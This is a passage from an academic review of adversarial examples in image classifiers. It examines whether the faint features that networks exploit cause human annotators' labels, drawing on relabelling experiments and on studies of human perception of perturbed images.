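They may have learned features that people do use. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) trained a simple classifier on the random-target pictures using only ten robust features, and it scored 23.5% on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) explains how this can happen. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a perturbation can shift it by 0.1. Random labels have no link with the feature at first. Shifting the feature by 0.1 towards each picture's new label creates a weak link in the right direction, which a network can learn from enough pictures. In the fixed-shift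 version, a cat with the label "dog" still has a value of 0.9, so the feature is linked to the wrong label. Goh's classifier scored only 6.81% there, which is worse than guessing. Therefore, only the fixed-shift result is good evidence for patterns that people ignore.

The definition of a non-robust feature has a related problem. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) showed that combining a useful robust feature with a useless non-robust one can produce a feature that is both useful and non-robust. For example, a score could combine furriness with a faint pattern that has no link to the class. An adversary could reverse the score by changing the pattern, but the score would predict people's answers only through the fur, which people do use. Engstrom and colleagues reply that a network relying on such a score would fail the fixed-shift test, because it would have learned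 to pair fur with the wrong label.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, raised the opposite doubt, that a perturbation may contain no predictive pattern at all. If an algorithm is turning a dog into a plane, it may make the picture slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. To prevent this, Nakkiran trained ten further networks and searched for perturbations that fooled the first network while the other ten kept giving the original answer. With a limit of 2.5, five times that of Ilyas and colleagues, the results on CIFAR-10 were:

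| Type of perturbation | Also fools a newly trained network | New network gives the ordinary label | New network gives the shifted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The last two columns refer to networks trained on fixed-shift pictures. With Nakkiran's perturbations, the network learned to associate the visible content with its wrong label, presumably because nothing else it could learn from predicted the label. These perturbations add neither a cause nor a correlate of people's answers, so a network's mistake doesn't by itself show that it was using a "non-causal" feature of the data.

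Nakkiran also built a dataset with no faint predictive patterns to find. Each picture is all black or all white with a little noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Some classifiers can withstand changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel value. But a network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels gave a different answer for almost every test picture when pixel values changed by 0.01. Engstrom and colleagues accept both results. They say they never meant to attribute all adversarial examples to useful features, and that fixing the accidental ones would leave the useful patterns in place.

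As Nakkiran points out, the fixed-shift result also implies that correct labels do not prevent a network from learning misleading patterns. Suppose someone adds the faint pattern for "dog" to every deer image, does the same for the other classes, and keeps all the original labels. People would find nothing wrong with this training set. But because the class names are interchangeable, a network trained on it should learn to call the "dog" pattern "deer", and would then give 43.7% of ordinary test pictures the name of the previous class. The patterns cannot have caused the labels, because the labels were assigned before the patterns were added.

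The last doubt is about where the new network gets its information. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, used it to label the 50,000 training pictures, and kept only the 18,768 it labelled wrongly. A new network trained on these unaltered pictures with their wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set. In another experiment, Wallace used a network trained on handwritten digits to label pictures of clothes, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on the clothes with these labels recognised 91.04% of real digits. Wallace concludes that the wrong labels carry information about the network that produced them, and that the relabelling experiment is a special case of one network learning from another's errors.

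In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues suggest that Wallace's first network might have associated green backgrounds with frogs and so labelled a horse on grass "frog". A new network trained on that image could learn the same association and use it to classify real frogs. They regard this as the same process that occurred in their own experiment. They add that copying alone can't explain their results, because Nakkiran's pictures also match the first network's outputs, but training a new network on them doesn't pass on what the first network learned.

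The green background shows why we need to specify whose answers a feature causes. In Wallace's training set, the background is a cause of the label, because the first network produced the label and might have answered differently if the grass had been brown. The background could still be only correlated with the answers people gave for the original photographs. In ordinary training, a network can also learn features that the people who labelled the data never used, so Engstrom and colleagues' comparison of such training to distilling features from those people is only loosely accurate.

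### Dividing adversarial examples into kinds

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) starts from the idea that a network can represent more features than it has units, as long as only a few of the features are present at once. The network gives each feature a direction that overlaps slightly with others, which researchers call superposition. Suppose the direction for "cat" overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 others. An adversary who activates each of those 50 by only 0.1 will raise "cat" by 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5.

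On this account, a perturbation towards "cat" may add weak traces of many features, including some that people would use if they were stronger, rather than one faint pattern found in ordinary cat pictures. People's failure to respond would then show only that these features have no effect at that strength. A feature that fails the intervention test in a perturbation might still pass it in an ordinary photograph.

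Gorton and Lewis support the general idea with experiments on small artificial networks, in which more superposition made the networks easier to fool and adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a widely used image network, they could measure superposition only indirectly, and perturbed pictures activated up to 2.8 times as many internal features as ordinary ones. They suggest that the relabelling result occurs because perturbations encode combinations of useful features, but they did not test this with a relabelling experiment of their own. They also acknowledge that superposition may be only one of several causes.

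Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, sorted individual perturbations by whether they use predictive features of the data. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points. A perturbation's score is the change it causes in the copies' average output, divided by the usual difference in output between ordinary pictures of the two classes. A score of 1 means that the copies respond as if the picture had changed class. A score near 0 means that the perturbation worked only on the attacked network, and Crawford and colleagues call such cases "adversarial bugs".

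For an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, the share of bugs depended heavily on how far each pixel value could change:

| Largest change to a pixel value (out of 255) | Successful perturbations with a score below 0.10 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 64.3% |
| 3 | 39.6% |
| 5 | 14.5% |
| 8 | 0.2% |

Bugs were also more fragile than standard perturbations. When the researchers slightly cropped, rotated or recoloured the perturbed pictures, standard perturbations still produced the target answer about 95% of the time, while the classifier returned to the correct answer on about 86% of the pictures with Nakkiran's kind of perturbation. The two kinds also differed widely as training data. Crawford and colleagues repeated the random-target and fixed-shift experiments with standard perturbations and got accuracies of 62.0% and 33.4%. With perturbations that did not transfer to the copies, the accuracies were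 11.3% and 7.8%, close to chance.

The weakest perturbations are the least informative about the data, because most of them exploit one network's mistakes. A high score means that several networks share a response, so the perturbation probably contains a predictive feature. But the score doesn't involve human answers, so it can't show whether that feature causes what annotators say or only correlates with it. Crawford and colleagues also expect no sharp boundary between the two kinds of perturbation. They estimate that manipulating predictive features in CIFAR-10 takes an average change of 0.38. The limit in the original experiment, measured in the same way, was 0.5, which was probably large enough for most of the pictures.

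## What published papers mean when they call a feature non-causal

The relabelling experiments did not show the perturbed pictures to people. Papers that explain adversarial examples causally assume that people do not respond to perturbations, so their explanations depend on the missing result.

### From unchanged decisions to nuisance factors

In their introduction, Zhang and colleagues argue roughly as follows:

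1. Adversarial perturbations usually do not change people's decisions.
2. If a perturbation changed a factor that matters for the task, both people and networks would change their decisions.
3. Therefore perturbations act on nuisance factors, which do not cause the label.

They cite two early papers on adversarial examples for the first step but did not test that step themselves. Zhang and colleagues state that their study involved no human subjects.

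Whether the second step can be false depends on what the label is. If the label is an annotator's answer, a factor matters for the task exactly when changing it changes people's answers. The step is then true of people by definition, and the conclusion only restates the first step. If the label is the animal's species, the step is a claim about human eyesight that can be false. For example, replacing a Saharan horned viper with a sidewinder would change the species, but few people would change their answer.

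Zhang and colleagues also say that people resist perturbations because they are more sensitive to causal relations than to statistical associations. *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhang and Li, 2020) likewise credits "causal reasoning" for a child's ability to recognise an elephant in any light. Causal reasoning may explain the elephant example, but a simpler explanation for why people resist a perturbation of a few brightness steps is that they can't see it.

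The introduction's conclusion then becomes an assumption of the causal diagram, in which content is the only cause of the label. The perturbation is a separate variable that affects only the perturbed picture. No arrow runs from any picture to the label, so no edit, however large, could change the label. Even if someone painted a horse over the cow, the label in the diagram would still be "cow", so the diagram cannot represent the difference between a faint perturbation and a drastic one.

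The diagram implies that style predicts the label even when the picture is given. The premise about people does not imply this, and it does not hold for an annotator who saw only the picture. Once we have the photograph, learning which lens took it might help us work out the species, but it doesn't help us predict the annotator's answer. In symbols, P(answer | picture, style) = P(answer | picture). A single feature can still correlate with the answer, as the vertical bar did, but this differs from the diagram's correlation, which remains when the picture is given.

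The training method also doesn't check what people respond to. It takes the part of a network's internal representation that the network's own label classifier ignores, adds some random noise, and treats the result as style. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under a standard attack was 54.4% with this method and 51.9% with ordinary adversarial training. That improvement is a reason to use the method, but it isn't evidence that the ignored part has no effect on annotators.

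### Holding the causal effect fixed

Tang and colleagues object, fairly, that it is circular to explain adversarial perturbations by saying that they exploit non-robust features, because Ilyas and colleagues use those perturbations to identify the features. Tang and colleagues propose that non-robust features are confounding effects, which they define as the difference between P(Y | X = x) and P(Y | do(X = x)). Here "do" means forcing the picture to be x, as in the manipulation of the bar pictures.

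An attacker adds a perturbation δ to the picture x to make a wrong answer ŷ more likely. Tang and colleagues write that this amounts to choosing δ to maximise

P(Y = ŷ | X = x + δ) − P(Y = ŷ | do(X = x + δ)),

subject to P(Y = ŷ | do(X = x + δ)) = P(Y = ŷ | do(X = x)).

The condition is that the perturbation leaves the picture's causal effect unchanged. They justify this by saying that perturbations are "designed to be imperceptible" and so may not alter the picture's meaning. Because the second term is then constant, anything the attacker gains must count as confounding. If a perturbation did alter the causal effect, they would call it "poisoning" and exclude it. An experiment in which people changed their answers therefore couldn't refute the account, because those pictures would no longer count as adversarial examples. This brings back the circularity they set out to remove.

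The definition would also make the confounding effect zero for every picture. The observed and manipulated probabilities are equal for an annotator who sees only the picture, as they were for the bars, and for a network, which computes its answer from the pixels. The formula makes more sense if the first probability is the network's estimate and the second describes people's answers, but then "confounding effect" means the disagreement between a network and people.

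Tang and colleagues' artificial dataset gives "non-causal" a clearer meaning. It has 12,000 pictures of triangles, squares and circles, each with small coloured blocks, and each block has an 80% chance of being the colour associated with that shape. Attacks on an ordinary network mostly repainted the blocks, while attacks on a network trained with their method altered the shapes. To make every attack succeed, they allowed changes of 128 of the 255 brightness steps, which anyone could see. The block colours are still non-causal, because the designers decided that the shape determines the label, and a triangle with repainted blocks is still a triangle. Calling the colours non-causal therefore requires no assumption about eyesight.

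For photographs, Tang and colleagues use other criteria. They say grass is not a valid causal feature of dogs because it also appears in other outdoor pictures and is missing from indoor pictures of dogs, a reason that concerns how reliably grass predicts dogs. Their training method instead assumes that the effect of a causal feature grows in proportion to how much of the picture a mask leaves visible, while confounding patterns appear or vanish abruptly. The masks imitate the retina, which samples the centre of the visual field most densely. They conjecture that eye movements help people ignore confounding patterns, but they tested the masks only on networks. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under a strong attack rose from 0% to 43.2%, while accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 94.4% to 86.9%.

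### Whether people's answers stay the same

Both papers test their CIFAR-10 networks with perturbations of up to 8 brightness steps per pixel value. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports how accurately people classified such pictures. The researchers attacked a network that was unusually hard to fool, and it misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures. Three members of the team and the AI model GPT-4 then classified those 2,629 altered pictures. The people's accuracy was on average 25% lower than on the unaltered versions.

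The researchers judged 727 of the pictures invalid because too few of the four people had recognised the original class. In 39% of these, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. The study was small, and the participants saw the unaltered pictures second, so memory may have helped them with those. Still, the premise that perturbations of this size never change people's decisions is false, at least for this network.

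Perturbations aimed at ordinary networks may affect people less, because faint patterns are enough to fool those networks. Results also vary with the method of attack. In *Assessing Robustness via Score-Based Adversarial Image Generation* (2023), a majority of viewers still gave the right class for 94% of 50 altered photographs, although the changes were larger than usual by one common measure.

The premise seems less likely to hold as defences improve. If a network relies on the same shapes as people, an attacker has to damage those shapes to fool it. Tang and colleagues observe this in their images, where attacks on the improved networks have to erase structure.

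### A survey of the word "spurious"

Few researchers spell out a causal argument in even this much detail. Bell and Wang searched the database Semantic Scholar for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut", and found 713 papers with at least one citation and a free copy. They screened a random 200 by hand and kept 49, discarding low-quality preprints and papers about unrelated "shortcuts" in network design. They added 16 frequently cited works from bibliographies, coded all 65 independently, and compared their readings to write a shared codebook. With an assistant, they then screened the remaining 513 papers and applied the codebook to the 222 relevant ones. A paper could count under several headings:

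| Standard for an acceptable correlation | Papers | Share of 287 |
|---|---|---|
| It holds in unseen data | 126 | 44% |
| It is relevant to the task | 104 | 36% |
| It does no social or ethical harm | 80 | 28% |
| A person would use it | 53 | 18% |
| It is causal | 12 | 4% |

The 4% may understate how many researchers have causation in mind. Some authors may see no need to repeat the statistical definition. The search would also miss papers that use only the terms "style", "nuisance factors" or "non-robust features".

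Coding papers by their wording also can't show which idea supports the others. Zhang and colleagues' paper fits four of the five rows. They call style irrelevant to the task, say that perturbations don't affect human decisions, warn that performance will drop when the link between style and label changes, and draw a causal diagram. A coder could tick all four rows without noticing that the argument starts from human decisions. Bell and Wang note that authors often leave the definition loose and use these standards to motivate a solution. They also say that their own list is not exhaustive.

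They criticise human-likeness as a standard for several reasons. Nobody has a complete account of human vision. Psychologists have mostly studied people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, and some findings about visual perception differ elsewhere. If a network must also work like a person internally, researchers need to know the building blocks of human thought. Otherwise, they could describe almost any rule as human-like or spurious. People also often want AI systems to outperform them or avoid their biases.

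Some of this criticism does not apply to the intervention test, which needs no theory of vision because an experimenter only has to edit a picture and collect answers. People still vary, so the test's results hold only for the group that answered. The last objection is about which features a network ought to use. A feature that has no effect on annotators may still be worth using if the aim is to identify the species correctly.

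### Grass behind a cow

Relevance is hard to use as a separate meaning because it requires a view of what the task is. *A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems* (2023) describes style variables as irrelevant to the task and recommends causal information as a remedy. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) similarly describes "non-causal" correlations in text as arising from factors, such as style, that don't directly change the content. Researchers working on images commonly count the object as relevant and everything else as irrelevant, as Singla and Feizi did with their "core" features. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) still calls backgrounds spurious in its title.

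At least four meanings of "non-causal" are therefore in use for images, and each needs different evidence:

| Meaning of "non-causal" | How to check | Verdict on the grass |
|---|---|---|
| Changing it does not change annotators' answers | Replace the grass and ask again | Non-causal behind a large, clear cow; causal if a distant brown shape looks like a cow only on grass |
| It is not part of the object | Ask what the patch belongs to | Non-causal in both pictures |
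| It does not stay predictive in new settings | Measure the link in new photographs | Depends on where the new photographs come from |
| A person would not use it | Study or ask people how they recognise cows | Non-causal if people say that they go by the animal |

The first and last rows can conflict because people don't always know what influences them. Someone may sincerely say "I look at the animal" and still call a brown blur a cow because it is in a meadow.

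The third row applies to collections of pictures, not to single pictures. Suppose again that 80 of 100 cows and 5 of 100 camels stand on grass. Guessing from the grass is then right for 175 of the 200 pictures. It would do about as well in new photographs from similar pastures. In photographs from a coast where only 10 of 100 cows stand on grass, it would be right for 10 cows and 95 camels, or 105 of 200, hardly better than chance. If all the animals are large and clear, replacing the grass may change no answers in either collection. Bell and Wang point out that researchers rarely say which new settings they mean, and that no rule could work in all new settings.

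Showing that a network uses grass doesn't answer any of the four questions. *Noise or Signal* (2020) found that carefully chosen backgrounds could make networks misclassify up to 87.5% of pictures whose foregrounds they could classify correctly. This shows how much networks depend on backgrounds, but researchers would have to show people the same pictures to learn whether the backgrounds also affect human answers.

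### Whether the causal vocabulary adds anything

The NeurIPS conference accepted Zhang, Zhang and Li's *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks* (2020), but in the published meta-review, the meta-reviewer called its causal aspect "somewhat decorative". Nothing causes the manipulation in the paper's diagram, so setting it to a value gives the same probabilities as observing that value. The meta-reviewer added that Zhang, Zhang and Li never used the model for a true intervention. In the published referee reports, one referee remarked approvingly that manipulations generally don't affect the label "by definition". The paper does define a valid perturbation as one that leaves the true label unchanged.

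The charge is largely right about how these papers use the word "non-causal". They assume that people's answers, or the true label, stay the same, and they use the word to express that assumption. But calling a faint pattern non-causal can also be a prediction that people would give the same answers if someone changed it, which goes beyond saying that they don't notice it. The prediction can fail, as it did for many of the 2,629 perturbed pictures. The result of such a test is both a fact about human perception and a causal fact, and nobody can obtain it from the labels alone.

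*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) compares ordinary networks with 20 that had undergone adversarial training, which should reduce reliance on faint patterns. The adversarially trained networks often relied more on backgrounds. This makes it less convincing to defend the terms "causal" and "non-causal" on the grounds that they predict what will happen in new settings. That defense assumes that a network that relies on causes of the label should keep working when mere correlations change.

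Suppose two measurements rise and fall together in the training data, but only one affects the outcome. A network would give the same answers on this data whether it gave the useful measurement a weight of 1 or each measurement a weight of 0.5. If an adversary can move the measurements by a total distance of 1, measured as in the relabelling experiments, it can shift the output by 1 with the single weight, but by at most √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71, with the divided weights. Adversarial training therefore favors using the irrelevant measurement too. If the adversary can instead move every measurement by up to 1, the largest shift is 1 in both cases and this advantage disappears, though it can return if the irrelevant measurement varies on a larger scale.

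The experiments fit this pattern. Moayeri and colleagues tested networks on pictures in which each object had a new background, taken either from a picture of the same class or from one chosen at random. Nine of the ten networks trained against perturbations of limited total size lost more accuracy from random backgrounds than ordinary networks did, compared with only five of the ten trained against perturbations with a limit on the change to each pixel. The networks trained against perturbations also did worse than their ordinary accuracy would suggest on photographs of household objects in unfamiliar positions and rooms, but not on blurred or noisy pictures, where the backgrounds still matched the objects.

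Moayeri and colleagues present this as in tension with Zhang and colleagues' explanation of adversarial examples, but grant that the two groups may be discussing different features, which is probably true. A faint pattern is called "non-causal" because altering it is supposed not to change people's answers, while a background is called "spurious" because it isn't part of the object. A network can rely less on faint patterns while relying more on backgrounds, so avoiding one kind of non-causal feature doesn't guarantee stability in new settings.

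Another of their experiments goes against the explanation more directly. They gave CIFAR-10 pictures a slight tint, mostly red for five classes and mostly green for the other five. They added the tint after the pictures were labeled, so it cannot have influenced the labels. Yet relying on it made the network harder to fool. The more closely the tint matched the classes, the more accurate the network was under attack, provided that the test pictures had the same tints.

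A non-causal correlation can also last. In an example from Bell and Wang, the tidal range and the brightness of the night sky both depend on the moon. Changing the tide would not brighten the sky, but one will keep predicting the other as long as the moon is there. The intervention test would correctly classify the tide as a correlate of the brightness, but we can tell that the correlation will continue only if we know about the moon.

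## Small image changes that alter people's answers

Only experiments on people can show which perturbations are causes of the label. Three such experiments differed in design. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed people perturbed pictures for less than a tenth of a second. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, let people compare two perturbed pictures for as long as they liked. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, computed perturbations from networks that were hard to fool.

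| Experiment | People | Viewing time | Size of the change | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | 38 | 63 or 71 milliseconds | Up to 32 or 40 of the 255 brightness steps | Which of two classes is this? |
| Veerabadran and colleagues | About 390 in each of three experiments | No limit | Up to 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps | Which of two pictures looks more like a cat? |
| Gaziv and colleagues | 119 | 200 milliseconds | Total change of up to 30, or about 20 steps if spread evenly | Which of nine kinds of animal is this? |

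### Brief glimpses

Elsayed and colleagues used photographs from three pairs of classes: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbages. They computed each perturbation to make ten networks assign the picture to the other class in its pair. The networks received pictures blurred towards the edges, much as the eye blurs them, so the perturbations could not depend on detail that people would miss. Participants briefly saw a picture, then ten flickering patterns that masked it, and pressed one of two buttons. People make mistakes at this speed even with unaltered pictures, which makes a weak influence easier to measure.

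Extra mistakes would not prove much by themselves, because any noise makes a picture harder to read. Elsayed and colleagues therefore also added each perturbation upside down. The flipped version has the same amount of noise, but it changed the answers of two further networks on fewer than 1.5% of pictures. People made more mistakes with the upright version, by between 4 and 9 percentage points according to a reanalysis of the same data by Veerabadran and colleagues. The difference did not appear in everyone. Accuracy was lower with the upright perturbation in 61 of 91 cases, counting each participant once for each pair of classes.

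In another condition, the image belonged to neither of the two classes that participants could choose. For example, someone deciding between cats and dogs might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog". For all three pairs of classes, participants chose the perturbation's target class more often than chance, so the perturbations did more than degrade the image.

Elsayed and colleagues say that these people were fooled, not that the picture had become one of a different class, because people with no time limit generally still gave the original class. They therefore judge hurried answers against unhurried ones, just as researchers can judge ImageNet's labels against careful relabelling. They add that anyone who hopes to fool unhurried people will need a better standard than human visual labels. If the label is defined as the unhurried answer, an edit that changes this answer also changes the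 label, so nobody has been fooled. People can still call the new answer a mistake only if they take the label to be a fact about the animal.

### Comparing two pictures without a time limit

When perturbations are weak and people have plenty of time, they nearly always name the visible object. Veerabadran and colleagues therefore showed people two altered copies of the same photograph and asked which looked more like a member of a given class. Both copies show the same object, so the object cannot guide the choice.

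Both copies might show an omelette, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants had to pick the more cat-like omelette in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like one in others. Their choices followed the perturbations about 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance, averaged over the four perturbation sizes. Because their answers changed with the question, they can't just have been picking the clearer or the noisier picture. A second experiment, which used a mirror image of the perturbation as the control, found a bias of the same size. In a third, people chose between a cat picture made more cat-like and the same picture made less cat-like, and the bias was 3 to 5 percentage points.

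Even changes of at most 2 steps affected people's answers. In the omelette experiment, people's choices matched the perturbation 52% of the time at this size. A network not used to compute the perturbations matched it 85.3% of the time.

People who picked the more cat-like omelette did not think it was a cat. When the researchers showed single pictures and asked for the class, people made relatively few errors even at 16 steps. The faint patterns pass the intervention test for the question "Which looks more like a cat?", but this experiment does not show that they affect answers to "What is this?". The second question is much closer to what annotators are usually asked. According to Veerabadran and colleagues, Ilyas and colleagues hold that networks exploit features that are "predictive but not causal". Whether that is true of these patterns depends on which of the two questions the label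 answers.

### When the effect is real but small

An experiment that finds no change in people's labels may have missed a small one. Suppose a faint pattern multiplies the odds of the answer "cat" by about 1.08, the same factor that moved answers from 50% to 52% in the comparison task. If half of all viewers call a blurry animal a cat, the pattern raises that share to 52%. If only 1% do, the share rises to about 1.08%, and detecting the difference reliably would take more than 100,000 answers to each version of the picture. Nobody has shown that the factor is the same for naming as for comparing, but the naming results don't rule it out.

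For the network, the factor is about 5.8. The effect on people would have to be compounded about 22 times to match the effect of a single perturbation on the network. The true ratio may be somewhat lower, because inattentive participants will have pulled the human figure towards 50%.

If these figures are roughly right, the pattern does influence the label, and the network's error is giving it far too much weight. This is a less serious error than relying on a pattern that has no influence at all. A network that imitated the annotators perfectly would respond to the pattern about as weakly as they do. Training on the proportion of people who gave each answer, as with CIFAR-10H, could in principle teach a network the right weight, but only with a huge number of answers.

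Labeling the pattern "causal" or "non-causal" doesn't show this difference of degree. With a threshold of one percentage point, the pattern counts as a cause of people's answers for the blurry animal but not for the picture that 1% of people call a cat. Researchers can avoid choosing between the two labels by reporting how much the answers change and for which pictures.

### Perturbations computed from robust networks

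Perturbations from adversarially trained networks affect people much more. Using the nine animal classes of Restricted ImageNet, Gaziv and colleagues computed perturbations from an ordinary network and from three adversarially trained versions of the same design. They measured the total change as in the relabelling experiments. Two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130 on this measure, and people can still recognise objects after random noise changes a picture by 30.

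The most effective perturbations came from a network trained to resist changes of up to 3. At a size of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original animal. When the researchers chose a target class, people picked it 60% of the time, against 11% by chance. The method also worked 55% of the time when it started from arbitrary pictures from the internet and social media instead of animal photographs, and 70% of the time when it started from pure noise. Changing people's answers typically took a perturbation about twice as large as changing those of a second network trained in the same way.

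Perturbations from the ordinary network hardly affected people's answers, and did not draw them towards the target class at any size up to 30. The relabelling experiments used changes only a tenth as large on pictures from the same nine classes. The result therefore supports Ilyas and colleagues' assumption that people would still see the original animal, at least when they see a picture for a fifth of a second and choose from nine names. Patterns that an ordinary network adds to a clear photograph are good candidates for predictive features that do not cause the label, though this experiment could have missed very small effects.

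By the same test, the changes computed from the robust network are causes of people's answers. This fits Tang and colleagues' observation that attacks on their improved networks had to erase structure. The size of a perturbation is not enough to predict whether it will change people's answers, since the two kinds of network produced very different results with the same limit on the total change.

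Researchers have also looked for effects inside the brain. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) describes subtle image perturbations computed to change activity at chosen sites in the macaque inferior temporal cortex, which handles late stages of object vision. The measured changes agreed with the predictions and were strongest at the chosen sites. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) tests models built from human brain scans, using perturbations too faint for people to notice. Models based on adversarially trained networks responded in a brain-like way, while those based on ordinary networks did not. Neither result shows how people would have labeled the pictures, because a change in neural activity need not change the answer.

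### Guessing what a machine would say

Some studies ask people to guess a network's answer instead of giving their own. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told participants that a machine had labeled some pictures in surprising ways, and asked them to guess the labels. Many of the pictures were "fooling images", which show no ordinary object but are confidently labeled by a network. One was a round golden blob that the network labeled a bagel. Given the network's label and a random alternative, people chose the network's label 74% of the time.

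Guessing a network's answer is a different task from labelling a picture. In one picture, a small patch of altered pixels in the corner made a network label a subway train as a milk can. Such patches can look like tiny versions of the object in the network's label, so someone choosing between "milk can" and a random label has a good chance of guessing the network's answer. The same person, asked what the picture shows, would presumably say a train, so the patch would cause the guess but not the person's label.

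The difference between guessing a machine's answer and labeling an image is clearest for handwritten digits. Zhou and Firestone showed participants digits that a network had misread after some pixels were altered, and asked which digit the machine had seen. The choices did not include the original digit. An annotator could give that answer, and the researchers who made the images had found that people did. Zhou and Firestone point out that people can separate what something looks like from what it looks to be. For example, a cloud can look like a dog but still look to be a cloud. A network has to pick a label in both cases, whereas annotators normally report what the thing looks to be.

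One of Zhou and Firestone's experiments asked participants "What is this?" and gave them 48 labels to choose from. Zhou and Firestone report that 90% of participants agreed with the network more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* and found that the average participant agreed with the network on only about 10% of the images, compared with 2% by chance. The 90% figure counts everyone who matched the network on at least two of the 48 images, plus half of those who matched it on one. By that method, about 45% of people choosing labels at random would be counted as agreeing with the network more often than chance.

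Average agreement was almost the same, again about 10%, when people chose from the same 48 labels but had to guess the machine's answer. The instruction probably matters little for fooling images because they show no obvious object, so people have no answer of their own to set aside. For the same reason, these images are weak evidence about photographs. They show how people label a pattern when nothing else in the picture suggests an answer, but adding that pattern to a picture of a dog might not change the label people choose.

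### Time, magnification and the answers on offer

How often people agree with a network's label for an image can depend on which other labels they are offered. Dujmović and colleagues showed people images that had fooled networks, and when the choices were the network's label and three random ones, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. When the alternatives also suited the picture, agreement fell to 28.5%, close to the 25% expected by chance. For example, a fluorescent orange curve that a network labelled "volcano" was shown with "table lamp", "missile" and "lighter" as the alternatives. The network had chosen "volcano" with more than 99% confidence from 1,000 classes, including those three. People seem to use features such as the colour and the curve to rule out unsuitable labels. Agreement was no higher for images that fooled at least nine of ten networks, and for these it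 fell slightly below chance when the alternatives also suited the picture.

The same question applies to an informal report in Fort (2025), *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. The note mainly corrects a published attack on a classifier that combines many views of a picture at different resolutions. The attack had allowed perturbations of up to 160 steps instead of 8. When Fort kept to the limit of 8, some successful perturbations also seemed to change what people saw. Fort showed two of them to a lecture audience, who chose from a limited set of classes. Most people took an altered house for a road and an altered sea for a mountain, as the classifier had done. Fort doesn't report how many people took part or how they labeled the unaltered versions. Two selected pictures cannot show how common the effect is, and people might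 have answered "house" if they could have typed any word. Still, the report is consistent with the larger effects that Gaziv and colleagues measured with robust networks.

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) lets people choose among ten classes or press "Cannot tell", which can reduce guessing. Without that option, people who saw nothing recognisable would still be right one time in ten by chance, and an experimenter might mistake this for recognition.

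Image perturbations can increase people's errors even when viewing time is unlimited. Veerabadran and colleagues repeated their cat-and-dog task online with 50 people and no time limit. The error rate was 13.5% with the perturbations and 8.9% in the control condition, about the same gap as with brief presentations. They suspect that perturbations of 32 steps sometimes hide the parts of an animal that distinguish a cat from a dog. If so, the extra errors come from losing a useful feature rather than gaining a misleading one. Gaziv and colleagues found much larger effects, which changed little across viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds.

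None of these studies varied magnification systematically, but it must matter for fine patterns. In the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues, a picture 224 pixels wide covered about 6 degrees of the visual field, or 1.6 minutes of arc per pixel. Normal eyesight resolves details of about one minute. Someone three times as far from the screen could not see a pattern that alternated from pixel to pixel, so it could not affect their answer. Zooming in might make it visible again. This is why *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* fixes the display size and enlarges small pictures without smoothing them. Zhou and Firestone note that some perturbations are too small to change any pixel on a monitor.

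*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a survey in which 330 people judged whether pictures had perturbations of 1 to 8 steps. The survey measures how well people notice the changes, not whether the changes affect their labels.

Which features caused a dataset's labels depends on the conditions in which its annotators worked. How people respond to an image flashed for 63 milliseconds is weak evidence of what made ImageNet's workers click. To find out, an experimenter would have to put perturbed images into grids like the ones those workers saw and count the clicks.

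### Pictures that divide robust networks

Perturbations from robust networks are effective at changing people's answers. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested whether these networks also sort pictures much as people do. They took four adversarially trained networks and, for each pair, searched for pictures that one network confidently put in one class and the other in another, such as "lion" and "race car". They searched the outputs of an image generator, so the pictures contain object-like shapes but are not small edits of photographs. This gave three pictures for each combination of six network pairs and 56 ordered class pairs, or 1,008 pictures in total.

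Sixty people each judged 168 pictures, with no time limit, and every picture received ten judgments. Participants chose between the two networks' labels without knowing where the labels came from, and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. The researchers then compared how well a network predicted each participant's answer with how well other people predicted it.

| Networks and pictures | Agreement between networks and participants | Agreement among participants |
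|---|---|---|
| The four networks, on pictures made to divide them | 48.6–51.3% | 85.0–86.8%, using the majority of the other nine |
| The same, counting only "certain" answers | 48.0–52.6% | 92.6–93.5%, using the majority of the other nine |
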